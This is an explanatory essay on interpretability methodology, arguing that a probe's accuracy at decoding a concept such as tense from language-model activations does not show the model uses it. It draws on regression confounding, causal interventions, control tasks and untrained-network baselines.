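# Explaining versus predicting in interpretability: whether a probe that predicts a concept shows that the model uses it

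## What a probe is and what it means for a model to use a concept

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a neural network's input from the numbers the network computes while processing that input. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Probes are among the most common tools of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers have trained them to predict properties such as part of speech, sentence length and sentiment.

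For example, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, ran English sentences labelled as past, present or future tense through two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and trained probes to predict the tense from the numbers inside the models. They then tested the probes on 281 sentences from a different collection. The best probe for each model had an F1 score of 1.0 on tense, the maximum on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Does this result show that the two models rely on tense when they produce text?

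Klerings and colleagues called their probe evidence correlational and went on to alter the models' internal numbers directly. Other researchers have been less careful. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) describe a growing body of work that trains probes to pinpoint the information a model relies on. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) remarks that early work largely assumed that a model uses whatever a probe can predict. Many recent papers explicitly disclaim this inference. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), for example, reports probe accuracy only as a measure of what a probe can recover and makes no causal claims.

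### Activations, directions and linear probes

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the lists from the layer below and computes a new one for every token position. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. An *activation* is the list of numbers, or vector, that the model computes at a given layer and position for a given input. In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation has 4,096 entries.

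If an activation had only two entries, we could plot it as a point on a sheet of paper, and the activations from a few hundred sentences would form a cloud of points. Past-tense sentences might lie mostly towards the upper right and present-tense ones towards the lower left. An arrow from the lower left to the upper right would then be a direction in activation space along which the two groups separate. The same idea applies to activations with 4,096 entries, although we can't plot them and there are far more directions to choose from.

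Here, a *concept* is a labelled property of the input or the situation, such as past tense or truth, that a researcher asks about. *What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used set of probing tasks and used an automatic parser to label the tense of each sentence's main verb. The researcher decides what counts as past tense before looking inside the network, and the network may sort sentences quite differently.

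A *linear probe* consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each entry of the activation, and a single number b, the bias. For an activation h it computes the score

w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying each entry of h by its matching weight and adding up the results. A positive score means the probe predicts "past"; a negative score means "present". With h = (2, 1), w = (1, −3) and b = 0.5, the score is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the prediction is "present". The vector w is itself a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction the activation lies. This is why Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a linear probe as a way of locating a concept as a vector. For three tenses the probe has a weight vector and a bias for each, and the highest score wins.

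The weights are learned from labelled examples. A common method converts the score into a probability of "past", 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), then gradually adjusts w and b to raise the probability of the correct label across the training examples. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a small training set perfectly without learning a pattern that holds for new examples, so the measure that matters is its *held-out accuracy*, the share of correct predictions on examples not used in training. Conneau and colleagues also made sure that no main-verb form in their tense task occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe can't score well just by memorising that "drove" is past.

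Even held-out accuracy means little by itself. If 90% of the test sentences are in the past tense, a rule that ignores the activation and always answers "past" is right 90% of the time. Researchers call this the *majority baseline*. Conneau and colleagues balanced their data so that the baseline for tense is 50%, and a probe must beat that before its accuracy counts as evidence.

### Decodable, used, used for this output

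A concept is *decodable* if a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations better than a stated baseline on held-out data. Tense is decodable in this sense from the activations of both Llama and Qwen. This is a real finding about the activations together with a probe, but it doesn't show what the rest of the network does with those activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

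Belinkov attributes the problem to the order of the work. Someone trains the network on its own task, and someone else later trains a probe on the activations without reference to that task. The probe's weight vector w appears nowhere in the network, and no layer receives the probe's score. In the tense example, the probe is even further removed from the network's computation, because Klerings and colleagues trained it on the sum of the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, divided by the square root of the number of tokens. The model's own layers receive the separate activations, not this sum.

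Another reason tense should be easy to predict is that English mostly marks it on the verb. The probes of Klerings and colleagues scored above 0.9 even on the lists of numbers the model looks up for each token before any layer runs. Any activation that keeps a decent record of the words in a sentence will also carry their tense, whether or not the model uses it.

A stronger claim is that the model uses tense to produce some output. After "She drove to the coast and", for example, a model might give "swam" a higher probability than "swims" because its activations carry the information that the story is in the past tense. If so, it uses tense to choose verb forms.

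But a researcher usually wants to know whether the model uses tense for a particular output. For example, they might ask it whether "A man played the guitar on stage" implies "A man made music". Even if the model uses tense to keep its stories in the past tense, it might give the same answer here whatever information about tense its activations carried. In that case, the fact that tense matters for "swam" doesn't help explain the model's answer about the guitarist.

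These claims are easy to confuse because phrases such as "the model represents tense" or "the model encodes tense" can mean any of them. Evidence for the weakest claim does not establish the stronger ones. A failed probe does not refute the stronger claims either, because the network's later layers are non-linear and could depend on information in a form that no linear probe can detect.

### Observing a value and setting it

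Observing a value can reveal a correlation, but testing whether a model uses that value requires changing it. A low reading on a car's fuel gauge reliably predicts that the car will soon stop. Yet a driver who pushes the needle up with a finger, without adding fuel, gets no further, because the engine runs on what is in the tank and has no connection to the needle.

The same test works on a network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a chain of equations. An input X gives a first set of activations H₁ = f₁(X), these give a second set H₂ = f₂(H₁), and these give the output Y = f₃(H₂). An *intervention* sets an activation, or part of one, to a chosen value and lets the network continue. If the researcher overwrites H₂, the last step f₃ stays the same but runs on the new value.

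Now suppose that H₂ has two entries. The first is +1 for a past-tense sentence and −1 for a present-tense one. The second is +1 if the sentence names a place and −1 if it does not. The last step multiplies the second entry by 3 and ignores the first. Suppose also that half the sentences are in the past tense, and that 80% of the past-tense sentences and 20% of the present-tense ones name a place. A linear probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 then predicts tense with 100% accuracy. Tense also predicts the output, which is 3 for 80% of past-tense sentences. But the output does not depend on tense. If a researcher sets the first entry to +1 for every sentence, the output is 3 in 50% of cases, the same as without the intervention.

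In causal inference, p(Y | h) is the probability of an output Y among the cases where an activation happens to have the value h, and p(Y | do(h)) is its probability when someone sets the activation to h. In the example, these are 80% and 50%. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to a model that refuses some requests. They argue that if a probe can predict refusal from a layer, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses supports the stronger claim that acting on this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested.

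Neural networks are unusually good subjects for such tests. A researcher can rerun the same sentence through the same network with one value changed, whereas an economist cannot rerun last year with a different interest rate. The computation from input to output scores is deterministic, so any difference in the scores comes from the change.

This gives a definition. A network *uses* a concept for an output if changing what its activations carry about the concept, and nothing else, changes that output. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, works out a close relative of it in detail. She asks for an intervention that makes probes for the concept less certain. Uncertainty here is entropy: a probe that gives "past" a probability of 0.99 and "present" 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and one that gives each 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, the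 most possible with two labels. The intervention must raise the entropy for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the way the later layers extract the concept, since nobody knows in advance how they do it. It must also leave the predictions of probes for all other properties roughly where they were. If the network's output on a given task and input then gets worse, the network was using the information. (Harding requires that the output get worse by the task's own standard, which is narrower than requiring that it change.)

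Most of the difficulty comes from the words "and nothing else". Harding imagines a model that has to fill the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher scrambles the information about which nouns are singular, but unknowingly also destroys the activation's information about how the sentence fits together, so the model may no longer be able to identify "man" as the subject. The preference for "waves" disappears, which seems to show that the model was using grammatical number, but the researcher can't determine which loss caused the change. Harding concedes that her condition on other properties is demanding and that practical work will have to relax it. She considers it an open problem which probes should stand in for the later layers. Her definition is best read as an ideal that actual interventions approximate to varying degrees.

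This definition also ties use to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that if what an activation represents depends on the task, each finding covers only that task and explanations lose generality. The objection has some force against a theory of what representations are, but much less against a test of use. A network can depend on tense when it continues a story but not when it judges an implication, and a definition that could not express this difference would hide what the researcher wants to know.

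Researchers have three main ways to intervene on a concept. *Removal* deletes the part of an activation from which a probe can predict the concept. *Activation patching* replaces the activation from one input, the recipient, with the activation from another, the donor. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to an activation to shift the output.

The gap between predicting an outcome and knowing its causes is much older than probes. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes predictive modelling, which fits a model to predict new observations accurately, from explanatory modelling, which fits a model to test a causal claim. A probe is a predictive model in this sense, whereas "the network uses tense" is a causal claim.

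## Explanation and prediction in regression

Regression fits an equation that relates an outcome to one or more predictors. A linear probe is a regression whose predictors are the entries of an activation and whose outcome is the concept label. With only two predictors, we can work out exactly when an equation that predicts well gives a wrong answer about causes.

### Three kinds of modelling

Shmueli counts any method that yields predictions as predictive modelling, even if nobody can interpret the method. Besides predictive and explanatory modelling, she describes descriptive modelling, which summarises the structure of a dataset without testing a causal theory or forecasting anything. A trend line through a plot of height against weight is descriptive if its author claims only that taller people tend to weigh more.

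Explanatory work usually starts from a theory about *constructs*, which are abstractions such as trust, poverty or anger. Shmueli's main example is a 2003 paper by Gefen, Karahanna and Straub on why people shop online. One of its hypotheses is that people are more inclined to use a shopping site if they perceive it as useful. Researchers can't measure perceived usefulness directly, so they use something they can record, such as answers to a questionnaire. Shmueli writes the theory as 𝒴 = ℱ(𝒳), where the construct 𝒳 causes the construct 𝒴, and the regression as E(Y) = f(X), where X and Y are the measured variables and E(Y) is the average of Y. In explanatory work, f matters because it is supposed to match ℱ, whereas any f that predicts Y well is good enough for prediction.

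Explaining and predicting differ even when researchers measure every variable perfectly, as Shmueli's own appendix shows. So this gap between constructs and measurements, to which she attributes the difference, can't be the whole reason for it.

She describes four aspects of the difference, causation–association, theory–data, retrospective–prospective and bias–variance. Research on eBay illustrates most of them. Lucking-Reiley and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the final price in 461 coin auctions on the coin's book value, the minimum bid, the length of the auction, the seller's ratings and whether the seller had set a secret reserve price. Their study illustrates the causation–association difference. They were looking for causes and concluded that a seller's ratings affect the price, but a forecaster only needs to know that ratings and prices go together.

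The coin researchers also chose their predictors on theoretical grounds. They left out the number of bidders, although it probably affects the price, because it is a result of the bidders' choices. They kept some predictors whose coefficients were not statistically significant. People who forecast auction prices tend to choose predictors based on the data, often with methods that give no interpretable equation (theory–data). The coin study also tested existing hypotheses on auctions that were already over, whereas a forecaster can use only what is available at the time of the forecast (retrospective–prospective). For example, the number of bidders so far is a useful predictor halfway through an auction, but the final number isn't available yet.

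### When a wrong model predicts better

The bias–variance difference takes some algebra. Let f(x) be the true average outcome for cases with predictor values x, and let f̂(x) be the prediction of a model that someone has fitted to a sample. For a new observation Y with the same predictor values, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂(x))

Var(Y) is the variance of the outcome around its true average at x. This error remains even if the model has the right form and its coefficients are exact. Bias is the gap between f(x) and the average prediction the method would give if we drew many samples and refit the model on each. Var(f̂(x)) measures how much the prediction would vary across those samples.

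For example, suppose the true average is 10 and Var(Y) is 4. Method A gives predictions that average 10 across samples, with a variance of 3, so its expected squared error is 4 + 0 + 3 = 7. Method B gives predictions that average 11, with a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Method B is biased, but it predicts better. Someone who wants to test a theory will usually prefer method A, because a biased model misrepresents what the theory describes. Ridge regression and similar techniques introduce this kind of bias on purpose, by pulling coefficients towards zero to make predictions more stable.

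In her appendix, Shmueli shows that the same thing can happen when a model leaves out a real cause. Suppose the true relationship is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

where ε is random noise with variance σ². One researcher fits both predictors. Another drops x₂ and fits only x₁. The second model is wrong, yet there is a general condition under which a model that omits q true predictors has the lower expected prediction error:

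qσ² > β₂′X₂′(I − H₁)X₂β₂

The left side is the variance saved. Each estimated coefficient adds σ² to the variance of the predictions, summed over the sample, so dropping q coefficients saves qσ². The right side is the squared bias incurred, summed over the same observations. X₂ contains the values of the omitted predictors and β₂ their true coefficients, so X₂β₂ is their contribution to the outcome for each observation. The matrix H₁ turns any column of numbers into its best linear prediction from the remaining predictors. Multiplying X₂β₂ by I − H₁ therefore leaves only the part of the contribution that the remaining predictors can't linearly predict.

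If the wrong model omits one of two predictors, and both have mean 0 and variance 1 in the sample, the right side equals nβ₂²(1 − r²), where n is the number of observations and r is the correlation between the predictors. With σ² = 1, β₂ = 0.3 and r = 0.95, this is n × 0.09 × 0.0975, or about 0.0088n. At n = 50 it is about 0.44, which is less than 1, so the wrong model predicts better. At n = 200 it is about 1.76, so the true model predicts better. The two models predict equally well at about 114 observations. The errors per observation, averaged over the predictor values in the sample, are as follows.

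| Observations | Predictors in the model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | x₁ and x₂ (true) | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 1.040 |
| 50 | x₁ only (wrong) | 1 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 1.029 |
| 200 | x₁ and x₂ (true) | 1 | 0 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 200 | x₁ only (wrong) | 1 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 1.014 |

This happens because x₁ and x₂ move together so closely that a small sample contains little information about their separate effects. With 50 observations, the standard error of the β₂ estimate is about 0.45, which is larger than β₂ itself, so including x₂ adds more noise than information to the predictions. Shmueli notes that the wrong model tends to predict better when the data are noisy, the omitted coefficients are small, the predictors are highly correlated, or the sample is small.

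Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991), in *Comparing the Predictive Powers of Alternative Multiple Regression Models*, expressed the condition in terms of explained variance. If the true model has t parameters and the misspecified one has m, the true model predicts better when

P_t² − P_m² > (1 − P_t²)(t − m)/n

where P_t² and P_m² are the shares of the outcome's variance that each model accounts for in the whole population. The right side shrinks as n grows. With enough data, then, the true model wins as long as it accounts for any more of the variance at all.

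### An error that more data does not cure

The comparison above includes the true model among the candidates. Often the true model is missing because nobody has measured the true cause or thought of it, so predictive accuracy may be a poor guide to causes even in large samples.

Suppose y = x₂ + ε, where the noise again has variance 1, and x₁ has no effect on y. As before, x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. A researcher who has data only on x₁ and y and regresses y on x₁ will find a slope of 0.95 and an R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression accounts for, of about 0.45. A regression on the true cause, x₂, would have an R² of 0.50, so x₁ is almost as good by this measure. Yet if someone raised x₁ by one unit and left x₂ alone, y would not change.

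A larger sample makes the researcher more confident in an effect that doesn't exist. With a million observations, the standard error of the slope is about 0.001. Held-out data protect against overfitting but don't reveal this error, because x₁ and x₂ are still correlated in new cases from the same population, so x₁ still predicts y.

Economists call this *omitted-variable bias*. *Multiple Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in words is

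slope of y on x₁ alone − slope of y on x₁ with x₂ included = (slope of y on x₂ with x₁ included) × (slope of x₂ on x₁)

In the example, the left side is 0.95 − 0 and the right side is 1 × 0.95. The bias disappears only if one of the two factors on the right is zero, which happens when the omitted variable doesn't help to predict y once x₁ is in the regression, or when it has no linear relationship with x₁. Here x₂ is a confound because it is correlated with x₁ and can produce the whole apparent effect of x₁ by itself.

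Omitted-variable bias can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, imagine a model of mortality in which taking medication predicts a higher risk of death. This doesn't mean that patients should stop taking their medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that medication lowers a risk score by 0.3, each unit of illness severity raises it by 1, and people on medication are on average 0.6 units more ill. A regression that leaves out severity then gives medication a slope of −0.3 + 0.6 = +0.3. This slope is still sound for prediction, since people who take medication do die sooner on average.

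Measurement error makes the problem harder. In the earlier example, x₂ is the only cause of y. If the researcher does record x₂, but with random error of variance 0.25, the recorded values alone predict y with an R² of only 0.40. This is lower than the R² for x₁, which has no effect on y. Del Giudice (2024) makes the general point in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* that some variables contribute more to prediction merely because researchers measure them with less error.

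Putting both variables in the regression only partly solves the problem. In a large sample, the slope is about 0.68 for x₁ and about 0.28 for the error-prone measure of the true cause. The researcher has controlled for the right confound and still finds a large effect of x₁. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated this situation in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* and found that the false positive rate could approach 100% when samples were large and measurements only moderately reliable. They are concerned with the same gap between constructs and measurements that Shmueli emphasises, since a researcher can control for a questionnaire score but not directly for the construct it is supposed to measure.

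### What identifies an effect

A causal effect is *identified* if unlimited data of the kind available, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. In the example, unlimited data on x₁ and y don't identify the effect of x₁, because the same data could come from a world in which x₁ causes y and there is no x₂.

The most reliable solution is a randomised intervention. If the researcher sets x₁ at random in each case, x₁ is correlated with x₂ only by chance, so the second factor in the formula for omitted-variable bias is zero. A regression of y on x₁ will then give a slope close to the true effect of zero, even if the researcher doesn't know x₂ exists.

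When nobody can run such an experiment, researchers rely on *adjustment*, which means comparing cases that are alike in the variables that might confound the result. Including x₂ in the regression is a simple form of adjustment. With an accurate measure of x₂ and a large sample, it gives x₁ a slope close to zero. The assumption behind it goes by the name of ignorability or unconfoundedness. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, states it for a treatment T that each person either receives or does not. Let Y₁ be the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y₀ the outcome without it. Ignorability holds if

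T ⊥ (Y₀, Y₁) | X

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among people with the same values of X, in other words, those who receive the treatment must be no different, in how they would fare with or without it, from those who do not. For any one person we only ever see Y₁ or Y₀, so the data can't confirm this. It has to come from knowledge of how people ended up with the treatment.

Adjusting for every measured variable can make an estimate worse. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (2019), Cinelli, Forney and Pearl warn that adding a variable to a regression can move a coefficient away from the effect of interest. Suppose x₁ and y are unrelated, and a third variable c is their sum. A regression of y on x₁ alone correctly gives a slope of 0, with an R² of 0. If we add c, the regression fits y = c − x₁ exactly. The R² rises to 1, so someone choosing variables by predictive accuracy would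 include c, but the slope on x₁ is now −1 instead of the correct 0.

Another common mistake is adjusting for a variable on the causal path. Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, give the example of smoking during pregnancy and infant mortality. A regression that controls for birth weight can understate the harm of smoking, because smoking does some of its harm by lowering birth weight.

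A researcher who suspects a confound but has no data on it can still ask how strong it would have to be to explain away a slope. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) summarises an approach that Cinelli and Hazlett developed for linear models and Chernozhukov and colleagues extended to non-linear ones. The size of the bias depends on how much of the remaining variation in the outcome the missing variable accounts for, and how much of the variation in the predictor. If only an implausibly strong confound could explain away the slope, the causal reading is more credible, but someone still has to judge which confounds are plausible.

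### Reading a predictive model as an explanation

Most of Shmueli's examples of confusion concern the opposite mistake from the one people make with probes. She criticises researchers who fit an explanatory model, find that it fits the existing data well, and conclude that it will predict new data. One ecology paper claimed to study how well one can predict which beetles live in a forest, but measured this by R² on the data used to fit the model. With a probe, the researcher has already shown predictive power on held-out data and goes on to infer an explanation from it. A better test of accuracy would not help justify that inference.

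Shmueli covers this direction in her appendix, where she quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan. They observe that applied researchers often conclude that a model with higher predictive validity is "truer", and they reject this inference because a simpler but less true model can predict better. Their argument depends on the sample being limited. Omitted-variable bias supports the same conclusion at any sample size, and it is probably the more important problem for probes, since researchers can often generate as many activations as they like.

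Del Giudice named this error the prediction-explanation fallacy and remarked that earlier authors had mostly discussed the other side of the issue. One example, from neuroscience, is very close to probing. Luo and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to predict a person's sex from the three-dimensional shape of the cortex, with 97% accuracy. They concluded from the classifier's weights that the main differences between male and female brains lie in a few scattered regions. But their method assumes that only a few features matter, so it would tend to produce a map like this even if the differences were widespread. Del Giudice claims only that the classifier's success doesn't justify their conclusion, not that the conclusion is false.

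The fallacy can also lead researchers to reject a real phenomenon. Several groups have trained classifiers to distinguish between emotions using brain activity, and the patterns that worked best differed from study to study. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett took this as strong evidence that emotions have no consistent signatures in the brain. Del Giudice replies that predictive models often differ in which variables are important even when the underlying phenomenon is stable, particularly when many variables carry similar information. So differences between the models are weak evidence that the phenomenon doesn't exist.

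This error is common in medical research. Ramspek and colleagues reviewed 180 observational studies from leading medical journals. Of the 47 that aimed to predict, 14 interpreted their predictors as causes, often by suggesting that patients could improve their prognosis by changing them. One study developed a score for the risk of dementia and reported that a higher body mass index had some protective effect. Romo and colleagues did a similar review of 40 papers on drug-resistant tuberculosis. Thirty of these had a predictive question or used predictive methods, and half of the thirty interpreted their predictors as causes. Researchers in these fields learn about confounding as students, so it would be surprising if interpretability researchers avoided the error.

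### Prediction as a test of explanations

Some statisticians see much more explanatory value in prediction. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, anticipated part of Shmueli's distinction by separating two goals of data analysis: predicting future responses, and extracting information about how nature connects the predictors to the responses. Breiman thought that most statisticians pursued the second goal badly, because they assumed that a particular equation had generated the data and then drew conclusions from its coefficients. For example, in one study of academic salaries, a regression with 25 other variables gave a statistically significant coefficient for gender, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman proposed judging a model by how accurately it predicts, reasoning that a model that gives the same outputs as nature imitates nature well.

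This would expose many bad equations, but not the regression of y on x₁, which predicts new cases well and is wrong about the effect. Breiman also gave a reason for doubt, which he called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories about the same event. About 140,000 regressions can be built by choosing five predictors out of 30, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest, though they can involve quite different variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data. We can't tell from accuracy alone which of the 32, if any, resembles the process that produced the data.

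Judea Pearl, whose work on causal diagrams underlies much of modern causal inference, revisited Breiman's paper in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020). He had originally read Breiman's paper as an attempt to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates the data, although the word "cause" did not appear in it. He objected to its emphasis on prediction.

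Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions, so a model can score high or low on either. Ptolemy's astronomy wrongly put the Earth at the centre of the universe, but sailors navigated by it successfully for centuries. Darwin's theory of evolution explains a great deal, but she counts it among the theories whose predictive accuracy nobody can test. She recommends that researchers decide in advance whether they aim to explain or predict, and then report how well their model does both. Predictive models also have scientific uses, such as suggesting causes to test later.

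Others have tried to bring the two goals closer together. In 2021 Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and several co-authors proposed classifying research by whether it aims at explanation or prediction and by whether it involves an intervention. According to a summary by Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs, they argue for more "integrative modelling", which uses causal relationships to predict outcomes in situations nobody has yet observed. Their suggestions include testing models across different domains.

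The example with x₁ and x₂ shows why this is a harder test than ordinary held-out data. If the researcher applies the equation y = 0.95x₁ to a new population where the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is only 0.2, its mean squared error rises from about 1.10 to about 2.52. Predicting the average every time would do better, with an error of 2. An equation based on the true cause, x₂, still has an error of 1. A model that keeps working when the correlations change is therefore more likely to be based on a cause. But if x₁ and x₂ are just as closely correlated in every population the researcher can find, x₁ will predict y in all of them, and the researcher will have to set x₁ directly to discover that it has no effect on y.

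## What a probe's accuracy shows

A linear probe is a regression, so it can overfit a small sample, and a probe for past tense can succeed by relying on something merely correlated with tense. Accuracy alone also doesn't show that the network uses tense, because that is a claim about how the activation affects the network's output, and the regression doesn't include the output.

### From regression to probing

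The researcher who regressed y on x₁ was wrong about what causes y, but at least y was in the data. A probe's training data are pairs (h, c), where h is an activation and c is the concept label for the input that produced it. The order of cause and effect is

input → activation → output

Tense is a property of the input, so a probe that predicts tense from h infers a cause from its effect, as a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. Whether the model uses tense depends on what the later layers do with h. Replacing all of those layers would leave the probe's data unchanged, so the probe's accuracy can't show whether the model uses tense.

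In the small network described earlier, the activation has one entry for tense and one for whether the sentence names a place, and the last step multiplies the place entry by 3 and ignores tense. Suppose a second network is identical except that its last step multiplies the tense entry by 3 and ignores place. Both networks have the same activations, so the same probe predicts tense with 100% accuracy in both, but only the second network uses tense. Because the probing data are the same for both, no amount of them can show which network uses tense. In the regression example, an accurate measure of x₂ would have corrected the error, but labelling more concepts in the same activations would not help here, because the missing information is in the last step.

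*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical methods, describes mismatches between what a method measures and what a researcher claims, which better statistics can't fix. One of its examples is reporting linear decodability as evidence that a network computes a concept.

In other respects, interpretability researchers are far better off than most social scientists. They can rerun the network with one value changed, and they can record every number in it. They know the complete causal diagram, because it is the network's own code. They can also build comparison networks, such as one with the same architecture and random weights, or one trained on altered data. A researcher who infers that a model uses a concept from a probe's accuracy alone makes no use of most of these advantages.

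The hard part is knowing what to change, because nobody has labelled the entries of an activation.

### Why high accuracy comes easily

The concept is a property of the input, and networks keep a great deal of information about their inputs. Mutual information, I(C; S), measures how much knowing S reduces our uncertainty about C. If C is the tense of a sentence S and the activation is a function h(S) of that sentence, then

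I(C; h(S)) ≤ I(C; S)

because processing a sentence can't add information about its tense. The two sides are equal if different sentences always produce different activations, since we could then in principle recover the sentence from the activation. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, draw on this argument to criticise the practice of simply looking for the most accurate probe. A perfect probe would do exactly as well on the activations as a perfect classifier would on the text. Its accuracy would depend on how clearly English marks tense, and would be the same for every network that loses no information.

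Real probes aren't perfect, so their accuracy depends on the form of the information as well as the amount, and having more dimensions helps them. If an activation has d entries, a linear probe can fit any labels on d + 1 sentences, as long as their activations are in general position. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means a probe could fit coin-toss labels on 4,097 sentences. Testing on held-out sentences exposes this kind of fit, but the extra dimensions also give the network room to keep many properties of the input at once, so training puts little pressure on a large network to discard information. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks of between 10 and 600 units on an artificial task. All of them did about equally well on the task, but probes had more trouble finding a property irrelevant to the task in the smaller networks.

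Using only very simple probes does not avoid the problem. Pimentel and colleagues used probes for part of speech to compare activations from BERT, a language model from 2018, with *one-hot* vectors. A one-hot vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word in question and a 0 everywhere else, so it encodes only the word's identity. When the probes had to be simple, one-hot and even random vectors almost always appeared to encode more about language than BERT did. Pimentel and colleagues called this result nonsensical, but it makes sense because a word's identity is the best single clue to its part of speech, and a one-hot vector supplies it in the form that is easiest for a probe to use.

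"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" recommends reporting the best accuracy that a probe can reach at each level of complexity. It also recommends harder tasks, such as dependency parsing, which requires working out the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. On that task, models such as BERT were far ahead of vectors that ignore context.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe does this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo's training could not have taught it these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word from the activation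 and remembering its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
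| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On the real tags, the linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units are almost equally accurate. But the larger probe also gets 92.8% of the random tags right, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is little evidence of how ELMo organises parts of speech. Cutting it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags and more than tripled its selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way of limiting a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity.

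The larger probe often labelled a singular name ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe found separate signs in ELMo's representations that the word was a name and that it was plural, and combined them into the wrong label itself.

Selectivity depends on the control task and the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probing needs controls but objects to the design of this one. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation, which is very different from a linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that extracts labels from a language model through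 prompts. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions whether control accuracy can be due to the probe alone, since the activations may also carry information that helps with the random tags. The table supports this doubt. The same kind of linear probe scores 71.2% on random tags at ELMo's first layer and 65.2% at its second, probably because word identity is easier to recover from the first.

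Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to a specific shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among activations at the same position in one of its controls. All 50 main probes did better than their controls. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on small networks trained to track parity (whether a count is odd or even) were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes stayed at about 50%. A gap that wide rules out mere memorisation by the probe, but either of the two networks that differ only in their last step could produce it.

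### Untrained networks as a baseline

Researchers can also test what a network contributes by running the same analysis on an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

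The paper applies a similar check to probes on BERT. It compares the trained network with B = 100 copies whose weights have been reset at random, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If seven of the 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 random networks.

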